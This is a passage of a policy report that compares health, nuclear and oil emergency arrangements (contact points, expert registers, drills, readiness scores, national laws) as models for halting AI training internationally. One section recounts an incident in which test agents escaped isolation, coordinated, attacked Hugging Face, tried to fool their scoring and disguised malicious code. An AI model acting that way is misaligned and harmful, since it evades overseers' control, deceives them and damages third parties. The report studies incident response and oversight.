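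The evidence supports only part of the common view. Problems with permission were three to four times as common as the lack of a round-the-clock system, but they were not the most common problem. About 53% of respondents worried about how the WHO would use their information, and the same share were unsure how to report an event. Better guidance could fix the uncertainty about reporting without changing anyone's authority.

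The view also underestimates how often offices fail to answer the phone. Offices seem to overrate how easy they are to reach. In the survey, only about one in ten reported a gap in availability, but in the WHO's drills more than a third could not be reached by telephone. The survey was worldwide and the drills were regional, but the difference in results is too large to dismiss.

A country can still report outbreaks when its focal point is poorly equipped and understaffed. South Sudan's had no official e-mail address or telephone line and too few staff, according to *Integrated disease surveillance and response in humanitarian context*. The country still notified the WHO of a yellow fever outbreak and of measles in 20 counties in 2019.

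Clearance helps prevent mistaken reports, which can bring travel bans on a country that has no outbreak. If a ministry has to retract one warning, others may ignore its next. A government could still let its duty officer send a short first notice without clearance, like the one in the Early Notification Convention, and require political approval only for the longer report.

### The new National IHR Authority

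The 2024 amendments require each state to name a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how the whole government carries out the rules. Earlier reviews had recommended such a body because focal points struggled to get cooperation outside the health ministry. Governments may give the new role to the existing focal point or to a different office.

The amendments do not change the focal point's own functions or give it the right to notify the WHO without clearance. A senior authority could shorten the wait by settling disputes between ministries beforehand, or it could become one more office that has to approve the message. The rule took effect only in September 2025, so it is too early to know which result is more common. Goddard and colleagues advise states to write down who does what and then test those arrangements.

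### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It gave no start date, and InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

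Details were still scarce two months later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. But public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Its operating hours are not established either.

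The two governments had also promised a further exchange on AI risks and benefits, "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 17 November the talks were still expected. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but it is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said both leaders should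 be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Triolo's order is right, because a contact point can pass on only what somebody has told it. An American duty officer who learns of a runaway AI agent from a newspaper has little to tell Beijing. Permission to share information would also be harder to get than in health. A message about a frontier model could reveal what the model can do or how a company's security failed, so intelligence and defence officials would want to read it first.

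Governments could more easily authorise an immediate warning about a break-in than one about a dangerous result in a training run. The victim may already have noticed the break-in, while disclosing the training result would give a rival valuable information. But the warning about training matters more for an AI halt.

The channel also has no central office like those at the WHO and the IAEA to keep the list current, test the lines and pass warnings to other countries. Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to cooperate on research and testing, not to handle emergencies. It is unclear whether the institutes or the leading developers keep a shared emergency contact list.

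A rival government may also choose not to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Routine tests reveal wrong numbers and unstaffed desks, but they can't prevent a refusal. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, exchanged test messages every hour.

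## Experts on call and the nuclear assistance convention

A contact point can pass on a request for help, but experts still have to travel to the country that needs it. Few countries employ people who can recover a stray radioactive source or treat severe radiation burns. The nuclear, health and oil regimes all have arrangements for borrowing specialists, but the specialists' own employers or governments decide whether they may go.

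### The terms of help

The Assistance Convention entered into force in February 1987 and had 128 parties by November 2023, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2023). A party may ask for help even if the accident happened in another country, either directly from another government or through the IAEA. It can also ask other countries to treat its patients. The IAEA forwards the request to states that may have the right people, can supply resources for a first assessment, and coordinates the help if the requesting state wants it to.

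Much of the treaty deals with legal questions that could otherwise delay a team. The text in Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2019) settles them mostly in the helpers' favour:

- The requesting state directs the operation on its own territory, but the sending state names the person who supervises its team and equipment.
- The requesting state may not arrest or prosecute foreign helpers it has accepted for anything they do in the course of their duties. It may not tax or seize their equipment either.
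- If the helpers cause injury or damage there, the requesting state may not sue them and must deal with claims from anyone else. It also compensates the sending side for helpers who are hurt and equipment that is lost. Wilful misconduct is the exception.
- The sending state may offer its help free or ask for its costs back, and it must consider the needs of developing countries when it decides.

A state can opt out of the immunity and liability rules when it joins, so a sending government has to check which of them apply. Either side can end the assistance at any time after consulting the other.

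### From a request to a team

In 2000 the IAEA set up a register of national teams, now called the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). Problems with the first version discouraged states from joining, and the IAEA redesigned and relaunched it in 2006. The network's manual, IAEA (2018), lists eight kinds of help states can register, including searching for lost radioactive sources, measuring contamination, treating patients and advising on a damaged reactor. A state submits details of its experts and equipment through its competent authority, the IAEA reviews them, and the state must update the entry at least every two years.

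RANET had 30 member countries in 2016 (IAEA, 2016) and 43 by March 2024 (Gulf Today, 2024). The 2024 figure is about a third of the number of parties to the convention, although every party must tell the IAEA what help it could make available, within the limits of its capabilities.

A request then goes through these steps:

1. The country in trouble fills in a form on the IAEA's USIE website, or sends a fax or telephones.
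2. An IAEA assistance officer searches the register for the right capability. If the need is unclear, the officer may recommend sending a small team to assess it.
3. The officer alerts the warning points of suitable countries, which reply with offers.
4. The requesting state chooses among the offers, and all parties sign a plan covering tasks, money, transport and leadership.
5. The team travels, or specialists work from home, for example by analysing samples in their own laboratory.

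The convention sets no deadline for assistance to arrive. Typical deployment times and the total number of requests since 1987 are not established. Japan made no request under the convention after the Fukushima accident, so RANET remains untested in a major reactor accident.

### Goiânia and Lia

The convention was less than a year old when two men took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, on 13 September 1987. They broke open the capsule while taking the equipment apart, then sold the remains to a scrapyard. The scrapyard's owner noticed that the caesium-137 inside glowed blue, and people passed pieces of it to relatives and friends. Specialists identified the radiation on 29 September. Although Brazil had signed but not yet ratified the convention, it asked the IAEA for help. Doctors and radiation experts came from several countries, including the United States,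 the Soviet Union and Argentina, but Brazilian staff did most of the work. They checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, four of whom died.

In December 2001, three men collecting firewood near the village of Lia in Georgia found two hot metal objects in the snow and used them to keep warm overnight. The objects were strontium-90 sources from abandoned Soviet generators. Georgia asked the IAEA for help in early January. A Georgian crew recovered the sources with the agency's support at the beginning of February, working in short shifts to limit each person's dose. Hospitals in Paris and Moscow treated the two worst-injured men, one of whom died in 2004.

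At Goiânia most of the harm happened before anyone knew there was an accident to report. At Lia about a month passed before the request for help, and nearly another month before the recovery of the radioactive sources, which required heavy shielding on a mountain road in winter. Foreign help was valuable in both cases, mainly for the patients and the clean-up. These were the easiest conditions for international assistance, because the host government wanted it, the danger was local and the helpers' own countries were not at risk.

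Brazil has since joined RANET as a provider. The IAEA reports that it joined because staff learn from helping abroad and membership lets the country show its expertise. These are good reasons to register, but they don't guarantee that anyone will be free to travel in an emergency.

### Who lets the experts go

Registration does not oblige a country to send anyone. The United Arab Emirates has registered a nuclear power company, a testing body and two hospitals alongside its regulator, but Gulf Today notes that any help must go through the country's own approval process. The United States has registered REAC/TS, a radiation medicine team in Tennessee. The team needs permission for every foreign deployment from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, according to *Response Assistance Network (RANET) Asset*.

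A hospital can usually spare two burns specialists to treat people injured by a lost radioactive source. In a large reactor accident, governments across the region would want their radiation teams at home, so fewer experts on the register would probably be available when the most were needed. The IAEA's own emergency centre could make up part of the shortfall, with 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to Energy Jobline.

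The WHO has the same problem on a larger scale. Its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), also founded in 2000, links about 300 institutions such as public health agencies, universities and charities. When a country accepts help, the WHO circulates a list of the people it needs and the institutions nominate staff, who usually serve for several weeks. Their employers generally keep paying their salaries, while the WHO covers travel and living costs. GOARN has sent more than 3,000 people abroad, several hundred of them during the West African Ebola epidemic.

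Employers can also recall their experts. In 2018 the US government withdrew its disease specialists from the Ebola zone in eastern Congo because of the fighting, although they were among the most experienced in the world. Attacks on health services pose the same problem in the 2026 outbreak, and the US withdrawal from the WHO probably makes American experts harder to get. It is unclear how many people GOARN sent to the 2026 outbreak.

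The WHO certifies emergency medical teams as whole working units instead of listing individuals. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, some foreign teams arrived without adequate skills or supplies and became a burden on the country. The WHO now sorts teams into types and checks them against minimum standards, which more than 40 teams have met. A type 1 team treats outpatients, a type 2 team must have at least 20 beds and be able to perform seven major operations a day, and a type 3 team must have at least 40 beds and intensive care.

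A host can learn from certification what it will get, which it can't learn from a register of names. But a surgical hospital built for earthquakes is of limited use against Ebola, which requires isolation wards and staff who can keep working for months. It is unclear how many certified teams worked in Congo in 2026 or how many of its treatment beds they ran.

Both WHO networks drew heavily on richer countries in their early years, and the WHO has since tried to build up teams in Africa and elsewhere. Regional teams are worth building even if they are less well equipped, because they arrive sooner and often speak the language. RANET has also used specialists from within a region. After a caesium source that went missing in Honduras in 2010 was recovered, specialists from Mexico inspected it.

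### Oil company staff at the IEA

The IEA planned to borrow its experts from the industry it would be directing. If members activated oil sharing, companies would send supply managers to Paris on loan to form the Industry Supply Advisory Group. The group would compare offers of spare supplies with requests from companies that were short of oil, and propose matches for the IEA's staff to approve. The IEA had little choice but to rely on industry, because few civil servants know which refinery can use which crude or which tanker could turn around in time.

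Managers on loan have a conflict of interest because they would see which competitors were desperate for oil and then return to their employers. Even an honest manager might be inclined to believe that a cargo should stay where it was. Governments can reduce the risk by keeping officials in the room, recording discussions and restricting what the managers tell their employers. The group has only handled exercises, in which no company stood to lose any oil.

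### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

AI has no register like RANET, and in July 2026 OpenAI chose its own investigators. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents (programs that plan and act on a computer by themselves) can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

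OpenAI (2026) says it hired the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done inside the two companies' networks. It also brought in two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The nonprofits reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and started work in its offices that evening. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the agreement's terms in unusual detail.

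Three people worked there for six days. They studied transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and their access improved with each visit.

| Visit | Transcripts available | AI processing limit, tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million |

A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 150 hours to read a 3-million-token transcript, and a century of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length.

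The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the attackers. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it submitted malicious code under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them but could not rule it out.

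OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The seven agreed questions did not cover whether its safeguards were adequate or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR took no fee but accepted free computing worth about $400,000.

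The investigation was still useful. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity. The Decoder had earlier reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The investigators also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions without the report disclosing it.

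The findings are therefore fairly strong evidence of what the agents did during those days, but almost no evidence of whether OpenAI should have prevented it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* addresses the failed safeguards, but METR and Redwood did not check it. The investigators also admitted that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they had considered whether their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They stood by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on developers for future invitations are not fully independent.

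Aviation handles this better. The US National Transportation Safety Board relies on engineers from the aircraft's manufacturer, who know the aircraft best, but the Board decides the scope of the investigation, can subpoena evidence and writes the conclusions itself. An AI investigator with those powers could use a developer's knowledge without needing the developer's permission.

### Who could inspect a data centre

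An inspection during an AI halt would require different people than the Hugging Face inquiry did. Some would count chips and compare electricity use with what the operator had declared. Others would read the machines' logs to tell a training run from ordinary use of a finished model. Most people with these skills work for AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers, so borrowing them would create the same conflict of interest as lending oil traders to the IEA. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have specialists in testing models, but an inspection would involve more than testing models.

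Finding enough inspectors could also be a problem. If governments wanted to check 50 large data centres in the same week with four people at each, they would need 200 inspectors with security clearance who were all free at once. One incident at a single company took three people six days, even with the company's help.

A register like RANET would suit incidents in which the host wants help. Governments could start one cheaply by listing experts, agreeing on immunity and confidentiality beforehand, and asking employers to promise to release them when called. It would not work for checking a government suspected of cheating, because that government could decline to request help. For that, governments would need full-time inspectors with a right of entry, more like the staff the IAEA employs to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

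## Drills and readiness scores

The IEA, the WHO and the IAEA all run drills because emergencies are too rare to keep everyone in practice. A register of experts or a list of telephone numbers goes out of date unless people use it. Trained staff retire or change jobs, companies merge, and a new computer system may not accept the old reporting forms. Legal powers can lapse too. The law that allowed the US to take part in the IEA's oil-sharing system was due to expire on 30 June 1985, 17 days after GAO published a report urging Congress to extend it.

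A drill can test up to four things:

- Communication: whether messages arrive and somebody answers.
- Procedure: whether staff know the forms, calculations and deadlines.
- Judgement: whether officials make sensible decisions with incomplete information.
- Political will: whether a government would accept the cost of keeping its promise.

Communication is the easiest thing to test in a drill, because a simulated message can travel through the same equipment as a real one. A test of judgement is only realistic if the people who would decide in a crisis take part and don't know the scenario beforehand. Political will is almost impossible to test, since a minister who gives away oil in an exercise loses nothing. But a drill can show whether a government has prepared to keep its promise, for example by drafting the orders it would send to oil companies.

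### How the United States narrowed an oil test

The first test of the oil-sharing system ran in Paris from 4 October to 18 November 1976, according to a summary on LegiStorm of GAO's report. Seven supply experts from oil companies stood in for the Industry Supply Advisory Group. The IEA's secretariat calculated how much oil each country should give or receive, and the experts passed the results to the companies. The companies then offered to redirect supplies, and the secretariat accepted or rejected each offer with the aim of matching those amounts. The test covered communication and procedure, and no oil moved. It also exposed a legal difficulty, because US competition officials had to monitor rival companies that were exchanging confidential data. Nine years later, the industry group still found the American monitoring rules burdensome.

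Larger tests followed in 1978, 1980 and 1983. In the 1983 test, the fourth, the United States tried out its new policy of letting oil prices rise until demand fell, with no price controls or government allocation. Ten state governments took part, along with 19 companies that regularly reported to the IEA and 27 that did not. GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the Fifth Allocation System Test* (1987) describes significant problems with many of the 27 companies' offers, which raised doubts about whether the offers were valid. The states almost unanimously said that the simulated prices would force governments to help poor and unemployed people. A congressional committee concluded that the US performance had made other IEA members doubt whether the country was willing and able to meet its obligations.

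The result was embarrassing but useful. In February 1984 the United States announced that it would generally release large amounts from its oil reserve early in a severe disruption, rather than rely on high prices alone. GAO found that the announcement gave other members more confidence. The committee also wanted the next test to cover more of the domestic response, including a way to divide the burden fairly among oil companies.

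The US government persuaded the IEA to make training in the international procedures the main purpose of the fifth test. Testing national emergency procedures and measures to cut consumption became optional, as did including companies outside the IEA's reporting system. The United States and others also blocked proposals to simulate price negotiations and compulsory supply orders.

In September 1984, US officials told the secretariat that no test could adequately reproduce the psychology of a real oil market. Their internal reasons were less technical. A briefing memo for the deputy energy secretary listed the aim to "minimize AST-4 controversy", because controversy over this fourth test might threaten US policies on oil reserves and free markets. A State Department official told GAO that the United States wanted to perform well and look like a credible partner.

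GAO agreed with officials that nobody could be sure people would behave the same way without real prices, but it called their conclusion that policies could not be tested an oversimplification. The energy department could have drafted a compulsory supply order and practised issuing it. It had no tested system for these orders, which were its fallback if companies did not volunteer enough oil.

The department also said there were too many non-reporting companies to invite. GAO calculated that 28 of them, together with the 17 reporting companies, handled 98% of US crude imports. California asked to take an active part in the test, but the department allowed states only to observe. Kansas commented afterwards, "you kept your word; our input was zero".

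The fifth test, in autumn 1985, used old supply data and no common price scenario. Participants reallocated more oil than in any earlier test, partly because an American rule stopped companies from storing surplus oil, so they offered it to other countries. The industry group, which had needed to badger companies for enough oil in earlier tests, now had too much and sent a substantial part of the American oil back.

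A committee of member governments concluded that the test had again shown that the system could handle a large disruption "effectively and equitably". That overstated the result, because companies had not negotiated over prices and governments had not needed to force anyone to share. Italy complained that the test left out prices, and one American company doubted that the system would work so well in a real crisis.

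The test was more informative about procedure. When organisers cancelled some of the agreed transfers, the industry group reallocated 24 offers, totalling 1.5 million tons, in two and a half days. But importers and exporters reported different figures for the same trade, so whether some countries would have received oil or given it depended on whose figures the secretariat used. A narrow test can therefore be worth running, as long as nobody treats success as proof that governments would share oil.

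A government that expects criticism has a reason to make the next test easier, and the United States had enough influence to do so. One remedy would be to require each test to repeat whatever went wrong in the previous one.

The IEA now runs emergency response exercises in which officials work through simulated supply disruptions. It also sends teams, including officials from other members, to review each country's arrangements. Reviews are better than drills at finding missing reserves or legal powers, but Australia's long shortfall persisted through several of them. Exercises would need to cover delivery as well as the vote on a stock release, because in 2026 governments voted quickly but delivered late.

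### Nuclear exercises at full scale

The IAEA tests the two nuclear accident conventions with Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, at three levels. ConvEx-1 is the routine check of contact points. ConvEx-2 rehearses one part of the system, such as requesting assistance or forecasting how an accident will develop. Belgium hosted a ConvEx-2 on countering misinformation during a nuclear accident, according to an EU statement. ConvEx-3 is a full-scale exercise that the IAEA holds every three to five years, so an official who serves for two years may never take part in one.

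The latest ConvEx-3, a 36-hour exercise on 24 and 25 June 2025, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant. More than 75 countries and ten international organisations took part, some of them remotely. The planned actions included simulated evacuations, iodine distribution and food restrictions (IAEA, 2025). The organisers added cyberattacks and threats to the plant's physical security, and used a social media simulator to test how officials informed the public. Seven countries sent teams that measured radiation from the air and on the ground, according to IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

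Participation has not grown in recent years. The 2017 exercise in Hungary involved 82 countries (IAEA, *Large-scale International Exercise Evaluating Response to a Nuclear Emergency Concludes*, 2017), and the 2021 exercise in the United Arab Emirates involved 75 (WHO, *CONVEX(3)-2021*, 2021).

The IAEA called the 2025 exercise a success and promised a report on areas for improvement. Without those detailed findings, an earlier evaluation is more useful for judging what these exercises achieve. The 2013 exercise in Morocco simulated an attack that spread radioactive material. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) found that countries exchanged information better than in 2005 and 2008, and that international organisations had made substantial progress in coordinating what they told the public. But it found "not much improvement (if any)" in how countries, particularly neighbours,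 consulted each other on protecting people, and with few exceptions they did not consult at all.

Three exercises in eight years had therefore revealed the same weakness, and it remained unfixed. Better software can speed up messages, but neighbouring countries that order different evacuation zones disagree about risk and cost, and an exercise cannot settle that disagreement for them. There was some progress by 2025, when Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures during the exercise, though it is harder to say whether they would do so in a real accident.

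Full-scale exercises also depend on volunteers. When the IAEA looked for a host for what became the 2013 exercise, only Morocco offered, even after the agency asked countries with nuclear power programmes to reconsider. The exercises are short as well. A 36-hour exercise covers only the first few shifts of a response like the one to Fukushima, which lasted for weeks. In 2014 the IAEA's evaluators recommended exploring longer exercises, but the 2025 exercise still ended within two days.

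### The WHO's Polaris exercises

The WHO ran its first Polaris exercise on 3 and 4 April 2025. It simulated the worldwide spread of a fictional virus to test the Global Health Emergency Corps, a new framework for coordinating national emergency staff (WHO, 2025). Seventeen countries and more than 300 people took part, according to a presentation by Scott Dowell.

Polaris II followed on 22 and 23 April 2026, with 26 countries and areas and more than 600 experts taking part. In this scenario, a fictional bacterium had reached 27 countries and the WHO had declared an international emergency. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) reports that Brunei tested disease surveillance linked to its airport and Malaysia dealt with simulated shortages of clinical and laboratory staff. Partner organisations listed the people they could send, and the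 organisers matched them with countries' requests.

The Bundibugyo Ebola emergency followed within weeks. Participants in Polaris had practised what to do after the WHO raises an alarm, so the exercise could not have revealed how slowly Ituri would detect the virus. A better test of detection would present a district clinic with a few unexplained deaths and measure how long the news took to reach the capital. It would involve far more people than an exercise for senior officials and would probably show worse performance.

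### Crimson Contagion and the missing masks

The drill that most closely matched a later disaster was Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises the US health department ran from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The main exercise, in August, included 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states.

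Sanger, Lipton and colleagues (2020) obtained the draft report on the exercise and described it in the New York Times article *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough protective equipment. Officials were also unsure how they could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to make essential goods.

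COVID-19 reached the United States about three months after the draft report, and many of the same problems returned. The federal government moved leadership of the response from the health department to its disaster agency in March 2020. States bid against each other for masks and ventilators. Health officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that the country might need in a severe pandemic.

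Three months was too short to build mask factories, but the shortage dated from the 2009 influenza pandemic, when the government distributed masks from the stockpile and then never fully replaced them. Deciding which agency would lead and telling states where to send requests would have taken little time or money. The exercise predicted failures well, but officials did not act on its results in time.

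The exercise gave little warning of the faulty test kits that delayed the detection of COVID-19 in February 2020, because its scenario involved influenza and began with the virus already in the country. Staff who took part may have worked better together because of the exercise, but a single case cannot show whether exercises improve performance in general, since nobody knows how the United States would have done without it.

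### Do high scores predict fewer deaths?

Comparing many countries helps overcome the limits of a single case. The best-known measure is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019. It used public information about laboratories, emergency plans, health care and other matters to score 195 countries on a scale of 0 to 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th, yet both had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person in 2020 than the United States or the United Kingdom.

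States also score themselves each year under the International Health Regulations. Kandel, Chungong and colleagues (2020), in *Health security capacities in the context of COVID-19 outbreak*, used these reports to classify 104 of 182 countries as operationally ready. Governments have a reason to score themselves generously, and a high score may mean only that a plan exists.

Early studies found that the scores predicted little. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) tested the index and a separate set of scores from outside evaluators in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*. Neither was correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Duong, King and colleagues (2022) found in *Strengthening national capacities for pandemic preparedness* that countries with higher scores, including on the self-reports,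 had fewer reported cases and deaths, but only for the first eight weeks after their first case.

Reported deaths are a poor basis for such comparisons because they make well-prepared countries look worse. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, with older populations, and COVID-19 was much deadlier for old people. These countries also count deaths more completely.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) addressed these problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal times, and so include people who died without a COVID-19 test. They then allowed for age:

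comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected from the population's age structure

The expected number of deaths comes from applying a reference country's death rate for each age group to the local population. Suppose an old country and a young one each have 2,000 excess deaths, but their age structures predict 2,000 and 500. Their ratios of excess to expected deaths are 1 and 4, so the young country did much worse. After adjusting for age and income, countries with higher index scores had lower mortality.

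This is the best evidence that the index measures something useful, but it isn't robust. The result appeared with one set of excess death estimates but not with those of the WHO or The Economist. Many countries lack complete death records, so the estimates rely partly on models. Some of the researchers behind the result had also helped create the index.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries and used a different adjustment for under-reporting and age. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. Trust may have made people more willing to follow advice, but a comparison between countries cannot prove that it caused the difference.

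Capacity probably helped, particularly early on, but not enough to outweigh how governments and the public behaved. The United States had the highest score, but other governments can learn from a high score only that a country has laboratories and plans, not whether its ministers will use them.

### AI exercises so far

Governments, companies and researchers have all rehearsed AI crises, mostly in tabletop exercises. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first AI security exercise in June 2024, with more than 50 experts, and a second that September. Participants practised sharing information about cyberattacks on AI systems. The agency used what it learned to write the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which covers how companies and government should exchange such information but not how to halt training.

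AI developers have promised drills of their own. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for safety drills at least once a year. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised exercises for several kinds of incident, including a pause in training. How many of these drills took place, and what they revealed, is not established. The voluntary pauses of 2026 were a more demanding test than any drill, but each company controlled its own pause.

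Research groups have run the most developed simulations of decisions by several governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and companies developing increasingly powerful AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Such games can reveal options and misunderstandings that planners had overlooked. They are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because the players know it is a game and the designers choose how dangerous the technology is.

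No published exercise appears to have rehearsed stopping real training runs at several developers at once. Such a stop would be easier to practise realistically than oil sharing, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. Governments could send an unannounced order to five developers, time how long each took to stop, and have inspectors check the drop in electricity use. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips for six hours would cost about $1.2 million, plus the time needed to restart. Companies and governments would lose little by obeying an order that they knew would end the same day, so the drill would measure their ability to stop much better than their willingness to stay stopped.

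## National laws that let governments keep emergency promises

Even in a drill, an official must have the authority to order a company to stop a training run. If national law gives no official the power to make a company ship oil or switch off its chips, a government that has signed a treaty can only ask, and the company can legally refuse.

Scott, the IEA's legal adviser, noted in *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies* that the agency's founding treaty required new legislation in most member countries. The United States passed its Energy Policy and Conservation Act in December 1975, before it gave its final consent to the treaty.

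### What the American oil statute allows

The act lets the president order companies to send oil to other IEA members. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, an order can cover any oil that a company under American jurisdiction owns or controls, and can set the price. The president must first send Congress the rule and a finding that the treaty requires it, and the rule lapses 12 months after Congress receives it. Since 1982, the president can use this power only if the IEA has also activated oil sharing. The IEA has never done so, which means no president has been able to use the power since then.

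The government needs only a presidential finding to draw down the oil reserve. The act also sets the terms of sale in advance. According to the IEA's *United States' legislation on oil security*, the energy department must sell the oil to the highest qualified bidder for at least 95% of the price of comparable crude.

The act also gives companies that follow a government-approved plan a defence against antitrust suits and breach-of-contract claims. They need the antitrust defence because oil sharing involves rivals dividing up supplies among themselves, which competition law normally forbids. In return, a federal employee must attend their meetings and someone must keep a full record.

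It is debatable how much the companies needed this antitrust protection. In the 1983 test of oil sharing, ordinary commercial deals had none, yet GAO found that these deals removed more than half of the imbalance between countries in the first round. But GAO also pointed out that nobody expects to be sued over a simulated deal. The lapse of the protection at the end of 1983 is better evidence, because the companies then faced a real legal risk. American companies stopped taking part in IEA work, and the IEA's Industry Advisory Board suspended its activities.

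The law also fell behind the IEA's practice. Members adopted joint stock releases as their preferred response in 1984, but Congress did not extend the antitrust defence beyond the oil-sharing system to cover them until 1998. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) acknowledges that this limit prevented the IEA from asking American companies for their views while it prepared the plan it used in January 1991.

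### Powers that kept expiring

Congress gave these powers an end date and repeatedly failed to renew them in time. The dates below come from GAO, the notes in the U.S. Code and the renewing acts, from the U.S. Congress' *Energy Policy and Conservation Act Amendments Act of 1994* (1994) to the *Energy Act of 2000* (2000).

| Powers expired | Congress renewed them | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1983 | 20 March 1984 | 80 |
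| 30 June 1985 | 2 July 1985 | 2 |
| 30 June 1988 | 19 July 1988 | 19 |
| 30 September 1994 | 22 October 1994 | 22 |
| 30 June 1996 | 14 October 1996 | 106 |
| 30 September 1997 | 1 June 1998 | 244 |
| 30 September 1999 | 5 October 1999 | 5 |
| 31 March 2000 | 9 November 2000 | 223 |

The gaps add up to 701 days, or about one day in nine between the end of 1983 and November 2000. The antitrust defence lapsed in every gap, and from 1994 the explicit powers over the reserve lapsed too.

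On the day the powers ran out in 2000, President Clinton (2000), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, complained that the Senate had passed a four-year renewal but the House had failed to act. By autumn the bill was stuck in the Senate, where a senator held it up until a colleague dropped an unrelated amendment about oil companies paying federal royalties in oil instead of cash, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2000). The Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meeting* (2000) announced an industry meeting in Paris that September on condition that Congress restored the antitrust defence in time, which it did not do.

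The government continued some work after its explicit powers lapsed. The Congressional Research Service (2001) records that the energy department's general counsel found other authority for an interim heating oil reserve in July 2000. In October, almost seven months after the lapse, the department finished awarding loans of 30 million barrels from the main reserve. An administration can act on its own lawyers' reading of the law, but an oil company that might have to defend itself in court will probably want a firmer legal basis.

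It was partly luck that none of the IEA's collective actions fell during a lapse in the legal authority for the US oil reserve. Congress extended that authority three times in 1990, including twice in the six weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It repealed the reserve's expiry clause in 2005.

A good argument for end dates is that they force legislators to reconsider powers a government could abuse, but legislators don't do that when they are quarrelling over royalties. A law on halting AI training could instead require a vote by a fixed date and leave the power in force until legislators decide to end it.

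### A promise to cut demand without a law behind it

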